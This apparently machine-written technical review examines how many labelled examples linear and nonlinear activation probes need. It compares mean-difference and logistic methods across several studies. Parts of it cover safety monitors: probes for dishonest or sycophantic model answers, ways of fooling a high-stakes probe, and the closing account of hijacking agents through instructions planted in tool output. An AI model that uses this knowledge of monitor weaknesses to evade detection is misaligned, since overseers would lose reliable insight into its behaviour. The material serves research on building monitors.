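With the penalty fixed at its default, the fitted probe does only slightly better on average than the mean difference. The two are within 0.4 points on the three smallest models, while the probe leads by 2.1 points on Llama-3.1-70B. The result also depends on the dataset, with the probe doing better on sarcasm and worse on common-knowledge claims for all six models. Tuning the penalty improves the probe by 3.1 points, putting it 4.0 points ahead of the mean difference.

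This is probably because the penalties range from a hundred times weaker than the default to ten thousand times stronger, so tuning mostly tries probes between the default one and the mean difference. On hate speech, where tuning gains 5.9 points, the default penalty was probably far too weak.

Differences in setup, rather than correlations among features, may explain some of the 4.0-point gap. Gao and colleagues standardised the activations for the logistic probes but not for the mean difference, so a few high-variance dimensions could dominate the mean-difference direction. They also measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold as well as the direction. The mean difference used the midpoint between the class averages as its threshold, while logistic regression fitted its intercept. Comparing AUROC on standardised activations would show how much of the gap remains.

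They also measured how much each direction changes with the training set by dropping a random fifth of the labelled texts and recomputing the direction, 20 times over. In the median setting, the average cosine between the resulting directions was 0.99 for the mean difference, 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the fixed-penalty probe. The mean difference was therefore the most stable method, although it was the least accurate. Its errors here come mainly from a direction that is consistently a little off, as in the hostility example.

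All of these results use each dataset's full training split. For smaller samples, Gao and colleagues offer a theory of penalised logistic regression in which the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. Its main prediction is that accuracy depends on the ratio between them, so twice as many dimensions would require twice as many labels. They tested the theory by training on six fractions of the data in each of 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Predicted and measured accuracies rose and fell together, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. That figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the penalty that gave the best correlation in each combination. They don't report the accuracy at each training size, and they didn't include the mean difference in this test.

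The theory can't explain why the fitted probe performs better when labels are plentiful either. It assumes uncorrelated features with equal variances, and under that assumption the mean difference also converges to the right direction. The theory describes only the error that comes from estimating weights in many dimensions.

### Nonlinear probes and the claim of 64 prompts

If correcting for correlations raises the ceiling, a more flexible detector might raise it further. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) used a nonlinear method called a Recursive Feature Machine. The method first predicts a text's label from its similarity to the training texts. It then finds the directions in activation space that change the prediction most, gives them more weight in the similarity measure, and fits again. After several rounds, the directions with the most weight serve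 as the concept's directions. The full detector combines these directions from all layers.

Beaglehole and colleagues say the method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They use it for both detection and steering, and the figure is a general description of the method, not a point on a learning curve for detection. Their test on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, used about 12,000 training examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the nonlinear probe reached 91.6 percent accuracy at its best single layer, compared with 92.0 percent for linear regression and 92.8 percent for logistic regression. Combining layers raised the nonlinear probe to 93.8 percent and logistic regression to 93.5 percent.

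Results on other tasks were mixed. For harmful requests to AI agents, using a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, the nonlinear probe had an F1 of 0.850 and logistic regression had 0.731. For toxic chat messages, they scored 0.686 and 0.683, and linear regression beat both with 0.734.

Gao and colleagues tested a related nonlinear method, xRFM, against their tuned logistic probe. Across all models and datasets, xRFM averaged 86.4 percent accuracy and the logistic probe 86.6. On CounterFact the logistic probe led by 1.9 points, but the lead disappeared when they kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the split. Leads of a point or two can therefore depend on how the test set was drawn. Since a well-penalised linear probe matches xRFM even with all the labels, there is little reason to expect nonlinearity to help with fewer.

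### What the published learning curves leave out

The broadest learning curves for probes come from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 classification datasets, with concepts ranging from the sport an athlete plays to whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. They used five standard methods: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each method, then used the test set to evaluate the method and setting with the highest validation AUROC.

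They added probes on sparse autoencoder features to this toolkit and found no meaningful average improvement at any of the 20 sizes. Each of these probes fits weights to only 16 or 128 features, which could reduce overfitting when labels are few. The result suggests that fitting fewer weights doesn't automatically reduce the number of labels needed, at least compared with a toolkit that already includes penalties.

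Mean difference isn't among the five methods, so these curves can't show where a logistic probe overtakes it. A logistic probe with a strong enough penalty would come close to a mean difference, but choosing that penalty is hard at the smallest sizes. With one positive and one negative held out, the validation AUROC can only be 0 or 1 (leaving ties aside), and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 gets a perfect score in 80 percent of such draws. Among fifty candidates, many will tie at the top, and the validation set can't be used to pick the best one. A builder is better off fixing a strong penalty in advance when there are so few examples.

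Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a fitted probe had apparently learned some of the annotators' errors, a risk that more labels don't remove. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of 1,000 labels. On the disputed sentences, a single sparse autoencoder feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 features did, and logistic regression on the activations did considerably worse than both. The three detectors were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the single feature must have done worse than the others on the undisputed ones.

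The mean difference is somewhat robust to errors of this kind if they are random. When a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, the gap between the averages shrinks by half, but its expected direction stays the same. Systematic errors, such as those from annotators who always accept a certain construction, would change its direction, just as they change a fitted probe's.

Fitted probes that detect machine-written text can level off early. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on the activations of Llama-3-8B, using scikit-learn's default penalty. One version fits a probe at each layer and averages their scores. On one subset from each of four benchmarks, the probes came close to their best AUROC with 10 to 100 of the roughly 1,500 available training texts. They improved much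 faster than RoBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, and their results varied less between training samples.

Quaremba and colleagues trained the probes on 100 principal components per layer, which they computed from the full training set even when they used only a few of its labels. The curves looked nearly identical without this reduction, so it probably gave the probes little unfair advantage. A better explanation for the probes' success with few labels is that the concept is so prominent. On Wikipedia texts, human and machine writing separated from layer 6 onwards along just the two main axes of variation. Neural networks with more layers did worse than the linear probe, which again suggests that there was little for a more flexible method to find.

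So a fitted probe with an ordinary penalty doesn't always need hundreds of labels. Quaremba and colleagues didn't plot a curve for a mean difference, so it might have levelled off just as early, or earlier and at a lower level. The closest method in their comparison, RepreGuard, also derives directions from activations but computes and scores them differently.

Curves comparing the mean difference with a logistic probe on the same labels, over a range of training sizes, are hard to find. The AxBench tie is at one size, 144 examples, and Gao and colleagues compare the methods at one training size per dataset. The crossover is therefore better supported by theory than by direct measurement. Anyone with a few hundred labels could measure it with little compute, because both methods use the same stored activations. The experiment would involve drawing many random subsets at each size, computing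 the mean difference and fitting several logistic probes with different penalties on each subset, and testing them all on the same held-out texts.

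## How the concept sets the number of examples

Probes for machine-written text levelled off after 10 to 100 examples, while one probe for instruction following was still far from its best at 80. Those results come from different probes, models and test sets, so the gap may have little to do with the concepts. Checkervarty changed only the concept and kept the probe, text generators and testing procedure the same. Instruction following still needed several times as many examples as the other two concepts, mostly because a probe trained on one kind of conversation often failed on the others.

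### Learning curves for three concepts

The three concepts were high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty tested them on 6,462 conversations of fourteen kinds. Four kinds were for high-stakes situations: chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues, and requests to AI agents that use software tools. Another four were for harmful replies and ranged from everyday requests to personal dilemmas. The remaining six were for instruction following, and each covered a different way of failing, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

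Four language models wrote the training conversations. A *general prompt* gave them only a definition of the concept and one contrastive example. A *detailed prompt* also described the kinds of conversation in the test set. Each learning curve has up to seven training-set sizes, usually with eight random draws at each. The probes scored every token's activation at layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, then averaged the scores, giving high-scoring tokens more weight.

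The *saturation point* of a curve is the smallest training size after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01 to AUROC. The half-gain size comes from fitting a formula to the curve:

A(*n*) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^−*k*)

*A*(*n*) is the AUROC with *n* training examples, *L* is the curve's lowest level, *U* is the level it approaches as *n* grows, and *k* controls how sharply it rises. *m* is the half-gain size, because at *n* = *m* the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half its total gain.

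| Concept | Saturation point, detailed prompt | Median half-gain size | AUROC lost by using 80 examples instead of 590 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 110 to 170 | 22 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Harmful reply | 110 to 350 | 22 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Instruction following | 350 to over 590 | 164 | 0.08 to 0.21 |

The ranges cover the four generators. Two curves that both rise from 0.50 towards 0.95 with *k* = 1 can be far apart at 80 examples if their half-gain sizes differ. A curve with a half-gain size of 22 has reached 0.85 by then, while one with a half-gain size of 164 has reached only 0.65.

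The individual numbers are rough. Random variation could move a saturation point by one step in the tested sizes, and for a third of the fitted curves the 95 percent interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. The difference between concepts is better supported. Across four probed models, the kind of test conversation explained 42 to 45 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size, and most of that came from which concept the kind belonged to. The generator, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10 percent.

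On the three smaller models, instruction following was again the slowest concept to learn, but the number of examples needed to reach saturation changed. Detectors for harmful replies needed 170 examples on Mistral-NeMo-12B and more than 590 on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. On Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, detectors hardly learned instruction following. A builder can therefore expect the order in which concepts saturate to carry over to other models better than a specific count such as 110 examples.

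The study also has one author, covers only three concepts and uses one main probe design. It used labelled development sets from the same sources as the test conversations to decide when to stop training, so every probe benefited somewhat from examples of its target that aren't included in the training counts.

### Why one concept needs more: the coverage test

Instruction following had six kinds of test conversation and the other concepts had four, so it may have needed more examples only because it had more kinds to learn. To test this, Checkervarty labelled every training conversation with its kind and, for each kind, compared the learning curves of probes trained only on that kind, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. All the probes in each comparison were scored on the same test conversations of that kind.

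A fourth measurement, the *transfer AUROC*, doesn't require learning curves. It is the score of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds. The table gives medians for generated conversations, followed in brackets by medians for existing conversations from the development sets.

| Measurement | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 (12) | 7 (9) | 11 (17) |
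| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 (16) | 18 (20) | 117 (75) |
| Share of the gain left without the kind | 95% (95%) | 90% (76%) | 67% (51%) |
| Transfer AUROC | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.59) |

With generated conversations, the median half-gain size for each kind alone is 7 to 11 examples, whatever the concept. Recognising a single way of failing to follow instructions is therefore not much harder than recognising a high-stakes medical record. The concepts differ far more when the kinds are mixed. Training on a high-stakes medical record helps a probe recognise a high-stakes chatbot conversation, so nearly every example in the high-stakes mixture is useful for every kind. Training on a needless refusal does little to help a probe recognise a reply that contradicts a document, though both are failures to follow instructions.

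The mixture's half-gain size divided by the single kind's is the number of mixed examples needed to match one example of the right kind. The median ratio was 1.2 for high-stakes situations, 2.1 for harmful replies and 5.3 for instruction following. If the six kinds of instruction failure had nothing in common, the ratio would be about 6. On a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds accounts for 79 percent of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other concepts with generated conversations, and 66 percent with existing ones.

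Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on existing examples of needless refusal performed near chance on every other type of instruction failure, but training on the other types alone preserved 85 percent of the gain on refusals. Refusals often share stock wording, so a probe trained on them may learn little more than that wording.

### Truthfulness: many datasets with ten examples each

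Detectors of truthfulness show a similar pattern. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on LLaMA-2-7B-chat to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3 percent accurate on that dataset but 54.4 percent accurate on eight others, where guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Training on 41 datasets, none from the same tasks as the eight test datasets, raised the probe's accuracy on those eight to 69.2 percent. The mean difference was 70.5 percent accurate, and prompting the same model with a few examples was 64.8 percent accurate.

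Liu and colleagues then cut the training set from up to 800 examples per dataset to 10, and average accuracy stayed about the same. Ten examples from each of 41 datasets still make 410, so this result doesn't show that ten examples are enough for a truthfulness probe. They also used 100 validation examples per dataset, another 4,100 labels, to choose which parts of the model the detectors should read. The experiment shows that the extra examples, up to 790 per dataset, added little once the training data covered many tasks.

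When the training set included examples from the test datasets, the logistic probe rose to 79.1 percent, but the mean difference rose only to 71.6 percent. The earlier example with hostility and informality showed a similar difference.

A probe trained on thousands of examples can still fail on an important kind that its training set lacks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Four of the types had about 1,200 statements each and ethics had 4,000. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Training on all the types together, including the lies, gave high scores on every type, so a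 shared direction existed that training on the narrower sets had not found.

How well a probe trained on some kinds of example detects other kinds also depends on the model. A probe trained on several of the statement types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version trained to act as an assistant. Someone who switches models may therefore need new kinds of example for the same concept.

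The angle between two directions does not always predict whether a detector will transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of truthfulness probes from different tasks had a cosine below 0.5, and that only aligned probes transferred. However, Checkervarty found that the mean-difference directions for different kinds were about equally close to right angles under all three concepts, even though the high-stakes kinds transferred much better than the others.

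Ying and colleagues explain how this can happen. The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, including thousands in which the activations hardly vary and which therefore hardly affect any score. Weighting the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations removes most of this noise:

weighted cosine = *a*′Σ*b* / √(*a*′Σ*a* × *b*′Σ*b*)

The directions *a* = (1, 3, 0) and *b* = (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 1/10, so they look unrelated. But if the variance is 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the other two, with no correlations, their weighted cosine is 100/109, or 0.92, because most of the variation in both sets of scores comes from the first dimension. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. A builder who already has test texts can measure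 transfer directly instead of computing cosines.

### A budget for six kinds of harassment

Checkervarty adapts the coverage test to estimate how many examples a new concept needs. The builder lists the kinds of conversation in which the concept appears, generates some positive and negative examples of each, trains a probe on one kind at a time and tests it on the rest.

For harassment, the list might contain the six kinds below. A language model writes 20 contrastive pairs of each, which makes 240 examples. Suppose the six probes give these invented results:

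| Training messages | Average AUROC on the other five kinds |
|---|---|
| Insults | 0.85 |
| Threats | 0.82 |
| Sexual remarks | 0.78 |
| Exclusion from a group | 0.72 |
| Publishing private details | 0.68 |
| Mocking praise | 0.67 |

The median is 0.75. With K kinds and a transfer AUROC of T, Checkervarty estimates the ratio R between the mixture's half-gain size and a single kind's as

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

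R falls linearly from the number of kinds, when transfer is at chance (T = 0.5), to 1, when transfer is perfect (T = 1). Here R is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.25, or 3.5. If each kind alone has a half-gain size of 10, in line with the measured 7 to 17, the mixture's half-gain size is about 35. With a transfer AUROC of 0.98, it would be 12.

Half the gain is rarely enough. By the fitted formula, 90 percent of the gain takes *m* × 9^(1/*k*) examples, which is 315 if *k* is 1 and 105 if *k* is 2. The rule for R can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which widens the range to roughly 50 to 630. The builder could therefore use the estimate as a starting point for a learning curve, training on 60, 120 and all 240 messages, averaging over several random draws, and testing on separate messages. If going from 120 to 240 messages still adds more than 0.01 to AUROC, it makes sense to generate more.

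On existing conversations, the rule came within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of the 14 kinds. On generated conversations, it came that close for 8 of 13, and all five misses were underestimates. The largest miss was for chats in which the assistant answers an old question again, with a predicted ratio of 3.1 and a measured ratio of 32. Transfer looks better between generated texts than between existing ones, perhaps because one generator gives every kind a similar style. A budget based on generated texts is therefore more likely to be too small than too large.

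The transfer AUROC helped rank concepts, but not the kinds within a concept. Without other evidence, a builder might as well divide the examples evenly among the kinds.

### What synthetic examples cost and where they mislead

Language models can write the examples cheaply. At the rate Wu and colleagues paid, the 240 harassment messages would cost under two cents. McKenzie and colleagues generated about 8,000 texts with GPT-4o in roughly three hours for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Checking the texts takes more work. Checkervarty used two language models to verify the labels in the harmful-reply and instruction tests, then checked 30 to 40 percent of those conversations by hand.

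The style of the texts GPT-4o wrote can also mislead a probe. When McKenzie and colleagues asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on particular words. They therefore had it invent pairs of situations first, then write a matching message for each. They also used a bag-of-words classifier to remove the texts with the most misleading words. The classifier was 88.9 percent accurate on the training data. Words like "crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor" and "delightful" predicted low stakes.

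The probe still learned some of these associations. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering", or placing a harmful request after a request for a holiday itinerary, could make it classify high-stakes text as low-stakes. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic texts, but the main probe averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, most of them written by people. Testing on more texts from the same generator would have missed most of the errors.

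Filtering may not solve this. Checkervarty took sets from an experiment in which language models wrote conversations to fool the probe, and removed the texts that a bag-of-words classifier could sort most easily. The average change in AUROC was close to zero.

The description given to the generator made more difference. With the general prompt, instruction-following probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.71 at 590 examples. The detailed prompt added 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators. For one kind of conversation, five prompts written by a language model that had seen the test data produced probes whose AUROCs differed by up to 0.23 at 590 examples. Prompts that stayed close to a given kind of conversation had nearly the same half-gain size, so the choice of prompt affected how good the probe became more than how quickly it improved. When a learning curve levels off too low, improving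 the description will probably help more than adding another thousand texts.

The best way to generate texts also depends on the concept. Combining texts from four generators helped with high-stakes situations, made little difference for harmful replies and usually hurt instruction following. Checkervarty cites *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026), which found that the generation strategy matters most for behaviours defined by the intent of a response and less for those visible in its surface form. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing the gap to a new domain may take much more diverse training data, which fits the Gemini probes' failures on long texts and jailbreaks.

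### Adding a few real examples

To test whether a few real examples could correct a probe trained on the 8,000 synthetic texts, McKenzie and colleagues continued training it on examples from the four outside datasets that had development sets. Half of the examples were high-stakes. Training on 32 examples improved the probe's average AUROC, and with enough of them it overtook the best prompted model, Llama-3.3-70B. With 256 outside examples, the probe first trained on synthetic texts still beat one trained on the outside examples alone.

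Before this extra training, the probe scored lower than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.916, while the paper gives the prompted model's as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. With false alarms on 1 percent of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55 percent. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored slightly higher than prompting, at 0.887 against 0.877. Prompting also used some labelled examples, because the researchers chose each model's prompt from four templates using labelled development sets.

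McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of several language models on the same synthetic texts. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probes on average, but the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B did worse, possibly because of poorly chosen training settings. The probes needed fewer examples than Llama-3.1-8B and about as many as a one-billion-parameter model. They didn't train the fine-tuned models on any of the outside examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether those models would have improved as much as the probes did.

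GPT-4o labelled both the synthetic texts and the outside datasets, so a high AUROC partly means that the probe reproduced GPT-4o's labelling of high stakes. In a hand-checked sample that excluded cases GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87 percent of the time and with each other 78 percent of the time. A builder who defines high stakes differently would need to label the 32 examples by hand, or the extra training would only fit the probe more closely to GPT-4o's labelling.

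## Rare concepts: training and testing with few positives

Only 16 of the 32 outside examples that improved McKenzie and colleagues' probe were positives, meaning high-stakes examples. For a rare concept, even 16 positives can be hard to find, while ordinary texts are available by the thousand. They are useful for training when positives are very scarce, but they help much less with testing, because the number of positives limits how well anyone can measure what the detector misses.

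### Finding positives at 1 in 10,000

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives base rates for some rare concepts in ChatGPT traffic. About 1 in 10,000 messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 5 in 10,000 contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are initial estimates, and OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change them considerably.

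If 1 in 10,000 messages is positive, someone labeling random messages will read 10,000 of them, on average, for each positive. After 10,000 labels, the chance of having found at least one positive is about 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 30,000 labels. At 20 seconds per message, 10,000 labels take 56 hours.

Screening requires much less labelling. The builder scores a large pool of unlabelled messages with a rough detector and labels only the highest-scoring ones. The rough detector can be a prompt, or a mean-difference direction computed from a few invented pairs. Suppose the pool has a million messages, 100 of them positive, and the rough detector has an AUROC of 0.9, with scores that are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes.

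| Messages labelled | Positives found | Labels per positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Top 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Top 10,000 | 30 | 330 |
| Top 100,000 | 70 | 1,400 |

When even a mediocre detector chooses which messages to label, the first thousand labels turn up a hundred times as many positives as they would without it. The number of positives found per label then falls quickly, and the last 30 are scattered among 900,000 messages.

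The builder can retrain on the new labels and screen again. *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021) did this to find rare road signs. It trained a classifier on the few examples available, picked the unlabelled images that the classifier ranked as most likely to show a rare sign, and added them to the training set. Even in the picked images, the classifier gave most rare signs a very low probability, but screening uses only the ranking. Two more elaborate few-shot methods did not improve the results further.

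In active learning, the classifier selects the items that people label next, often those it is least sure about. *SIMILAR* (2021) notes that standard versions may pick few examples of a rare class, and proposes using a small set of known rare examples to search for similar ones. Both studies used images, but the procedures need only a score or a similarity for each item, so they should also work on texts.

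However, screening favours positives like those the rough detector already recognises. Suppose the 100 harassing messages are 50 threats and 50 pieces of mocking praise, and the screen finds 18 threats and 2 pieces of mocking praise. A detector trained on these 20 learns mostly from threats. If it catches 90 percent of threats and 20 percent of mocking praise, its true recall is 55 percent, but its recall would appear to be 83 percent when measured on new positives from the same screen. *RareGAN* (2022), which generates images of rare classes, describes a similar bias when a model trains only on actively selected examples, and counters it by also using all the unlabelled images.

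Checking a random sample of the low-scoring messages would reveal the bias, but it takes more labeling than the original search for positives, because only about 1 message in 14,000 is positive below the top 10,000 in the example. Comparing the results of screens that work in different ways, such as a prompt and user reports, takes less labeling. If the prompt finds 30 positives, user reports find 20 and 10 appear in both, the pool should contain about 30 × 20 / 10 = 60 positives. This estimate assumes the screens miss messages independently. If both tend to miss mocking praise, the true total is higher.

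### Ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones

After screening for positives, the builder has to decide how many negatives to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this in a study that first appeared in September 2025 as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They compared balanced training sets, with as many negatives as positives, to sets that kept the few positives but used every available negative.

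One task was to detect spam in Enron-Spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations, with 1,750 negatives in the unbalanced sets. The other, with 340 negatives, was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that separates dishonesty from ignorance. In MASK, the model is first given a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, to establish what it believes. It is then put under pressure, for example by being told that the user's boss insists on a different year. Tyagi and Heimersheim used only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure.

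They trained 13 versions of their probes with ten random shuffles of the data and tested them on balanced sets. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five versions with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives. Recall is the share of positives a probe detects when it wrongly flags 1 percent of negatives.

| Test texts | Training positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
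|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With 1 to 10 positives, using every negative clearly helped on both tasks. With 50 to 150 positives, AUROC hardly changed, although recall on MASK still rose by 0.041. Choosing the five best versions after seeing their results may make the averages slightly too high.

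The SMS rows come from probes trained on emails and tested on text messages. In this test, the extra negatives hurt as much as they helped. All 1,750 were Enron emails, so the probes probably learned more about how spam differs from office email than about how it differs from a text message between friends. Builders who can choose their negatives should take them from the kind of text the detector will run on.

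The sampling-error formula for the mean difference explains part of the pattern. With 10 positives, going from 10 to 1,750 negatives nearly halves the error term. With 100 positives, the extra negatives also nearly halve the error term, but it is smaller to begin with, so the detector improves less.

Negatives can do more for a method that corrects for covariance. If positives and negatives vary in the same way around their averages, thousands of negatives are enough to estimate that variation, and the few positives are needed only to locate their own average. The earlier example with 100 dimensions, in which features were correlated in pairs and the classes differed on one feature, shows how large the effect can be:

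| Method | Positives | Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 10 | 10 | 0.68 |
| Mean difference | 10 | 1,750 | 0.73 |
| Mean difference with covariance correction | 10 | 1,750 | 0.95 |

The gain in practice will be smaller, because the example suits the correction unusually well and real activations have thousands of dimensions. Still, the example suggests that someone with ten positives and plenty of ordinary texts should try the corrected direction, with a constant added to the variances. Tyagi and Heimersheim leave both the plain and the corrected mean difference for future work.

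A fitted probe also needs an adjustment for class imbalance. With 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, a classifier that labels every email ordinary is 99.4 percent accurate, so unweighted training gives the spam very little influence. Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the errors so that both classes counted equally, and each spam email counted as much as 175 ordinary ones. They found that this worked better than balancing the classes by weighted sampling. Attention probes had lower AUROCs with the unbalanced sets, but often reached high recall when trained on balanced ones.

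In their main results, they used the same penalty for every training size. They also tried choosing it by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the labelled data and checking on the rest), but the stated training sizes leave out the positives used for this. Under Perez and colleagues' counting rule, those probes used more than the stated 1 to 10 positives.

When the spam task was repeated on Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models often needed fewer positives, most noticeably between 1 and 10. The trend was uneven, though. On the SMS messages, the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than the 4-billion-parameter one. Each model was probed at a single layer, so part of the unevenness could come from the choice of layer.

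### Having a language model write more spam

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried adding positives written by GPT-4o-mini. They gave it the 1 to 10 real spam emails and everything it had written so far, and asked for up to five more at a time. The prompt ruled out minor rewordings, and a script rejected exact duplicates. At 2x, half of the positives are synthetic, and at 20x, 19 out of 20 are.

For the five best probes, 2x gave the best results, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104. Doubling the number of real emails gave about the same improvement, so each synthetic email helped roughly as much as a real one. Averaged over all 13 versions, 3x did best. Performance got worse at 10x and 20x, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. On the SMS messages, 3x to 5x tended to help, but higher ratios did not help consistently.

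A likely reason is that the real emails limit what the synthetic ones can add. Nineteen variations on one lottery scam improve the estimate of what lottery scams look like but add little information about fake invoices. The synthetic emails also share GPT-4o-mini's style, which acts like a flaw common to every contrastive pair, so adding more of them makes the detector more sensitive to that style. Tyagi and Heimersheim read the synthetic emails and found some that were highly similar despite the duplicate check.

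GPT-4o-mini was also trained on a great deal of spam, so the examples it writes can include things that the real emails lack. That advantage may disappear for a concept that rarely appears in the writing model's training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim ultimately want to detect dishonest behaviour by advanced models, and they doubt that anyone could easily verify whether generated examples of it were realistic or varied enough.

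### Averages and fitted probes with synthetic positives

The useful amount of synthetic text depended on the type of probe. Probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving at ratios of 10x and 20x. Ordinary linear probes improved moderately, but the gain tapered off at the highest ratios. A method that scores a text by comparing its cosine similarity to each class average got much worse as the ratio rose.

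Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that repetitive synthetic texts pull the average away from real spam. Every text has equal weight in an average, so ten variations on one scam count as much as ten different scams. A lightly penalised logistic probe depends mainly on the texts closest to the boundary, so a cluster of near-copies far from the boundary would change its direction much less. A builder using a mean difference might therefore include at most one or two synthetic positives for each real one, or give the synthetic ones less weight.

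The cosine method is related to the mean difference but isn't the same. For an activation *x* and class averages *a*₊ and *a*₋, its score is

score = cos(*x*, *a*₊) − cos(*x*, *a*₋)

Cosine ignores length, so the method scales both averages to length 1 before comparing them and also ignores the length of *x*. This matters in the example with four harassment messages. The class averages there are (5, 2) and (2, 1), which point in similar directions but differ greatly in length. The mean difference separated the four messages perfectly:

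| Activation | Harassing? | Mean difference | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | yes | 21 | −0.003 |
| (4, 1) | yes | 13 | 0.015 |
| (3, 0) | no | 9 | 0.034 |
| (1, 2) | no | 5 | −0.053 |

The cosine method scores a harmless message highest, and its AUROC is 0.5. The cosine and mean-difference methods would give nearly the same ranking if the two averages had equal lengths and all activations were about equally long. Results for the cosine method are therefore only indirect evidence about the mean difference. Both methods should be sensitive to repetitive positives, since both depend on the averages.

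### Negatives that are too easy

Thousands of random negatives may include hardly any of the texts that a detector is most likely to confuse with the concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, for example, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for single neurons in small language models that respond to a particular feature, such as the title of a scientific paper. One neuron separated title tokens from random other tokens with an F1 above 0.95. Across a larger body of text, though, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section headings accounted for the rest.

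Random sampling missed the headings because they are rare too. Suppose a million tokens include 1,000 title tokens and 1,200 section-heading tokens, and the neuron responds to 95 percent of the title tokens and all of the heading tokens. A test with 1,000 random negatives would include only about one heading token, so F1 would be about 0.97. Over the full million tokens, the neuron would respond to 950 title tokens and 1,200 heading tokens, so only 44 percent of its activations would be correct.

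Every choice of negatives leaves something untested. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for politicians. If the negatives are random words, a detector that responds to any person's name will score well. If they are the names of other people, the detector might be responding to political content in general. Similarly, a harassment detector tested against random messages could be detecting anger, and one tested only against angry messages could wrongly flag ordinary messages of a kind the test left out.

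*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how much a detector's precision depends on the mix of negatives in the test. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in a tool's output. One of the detectors was a logistic regression that used the tools the agent had called and features such as the length of the run. It raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of ordinary runs and 38.7 percent of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. If 2 percent of runs were attacks, its precision would be 11.7 percent when all the negatives were ordinary runs, 7.6 percent with the benchmark's own mix and 3.9 percent when all were hard negatives.

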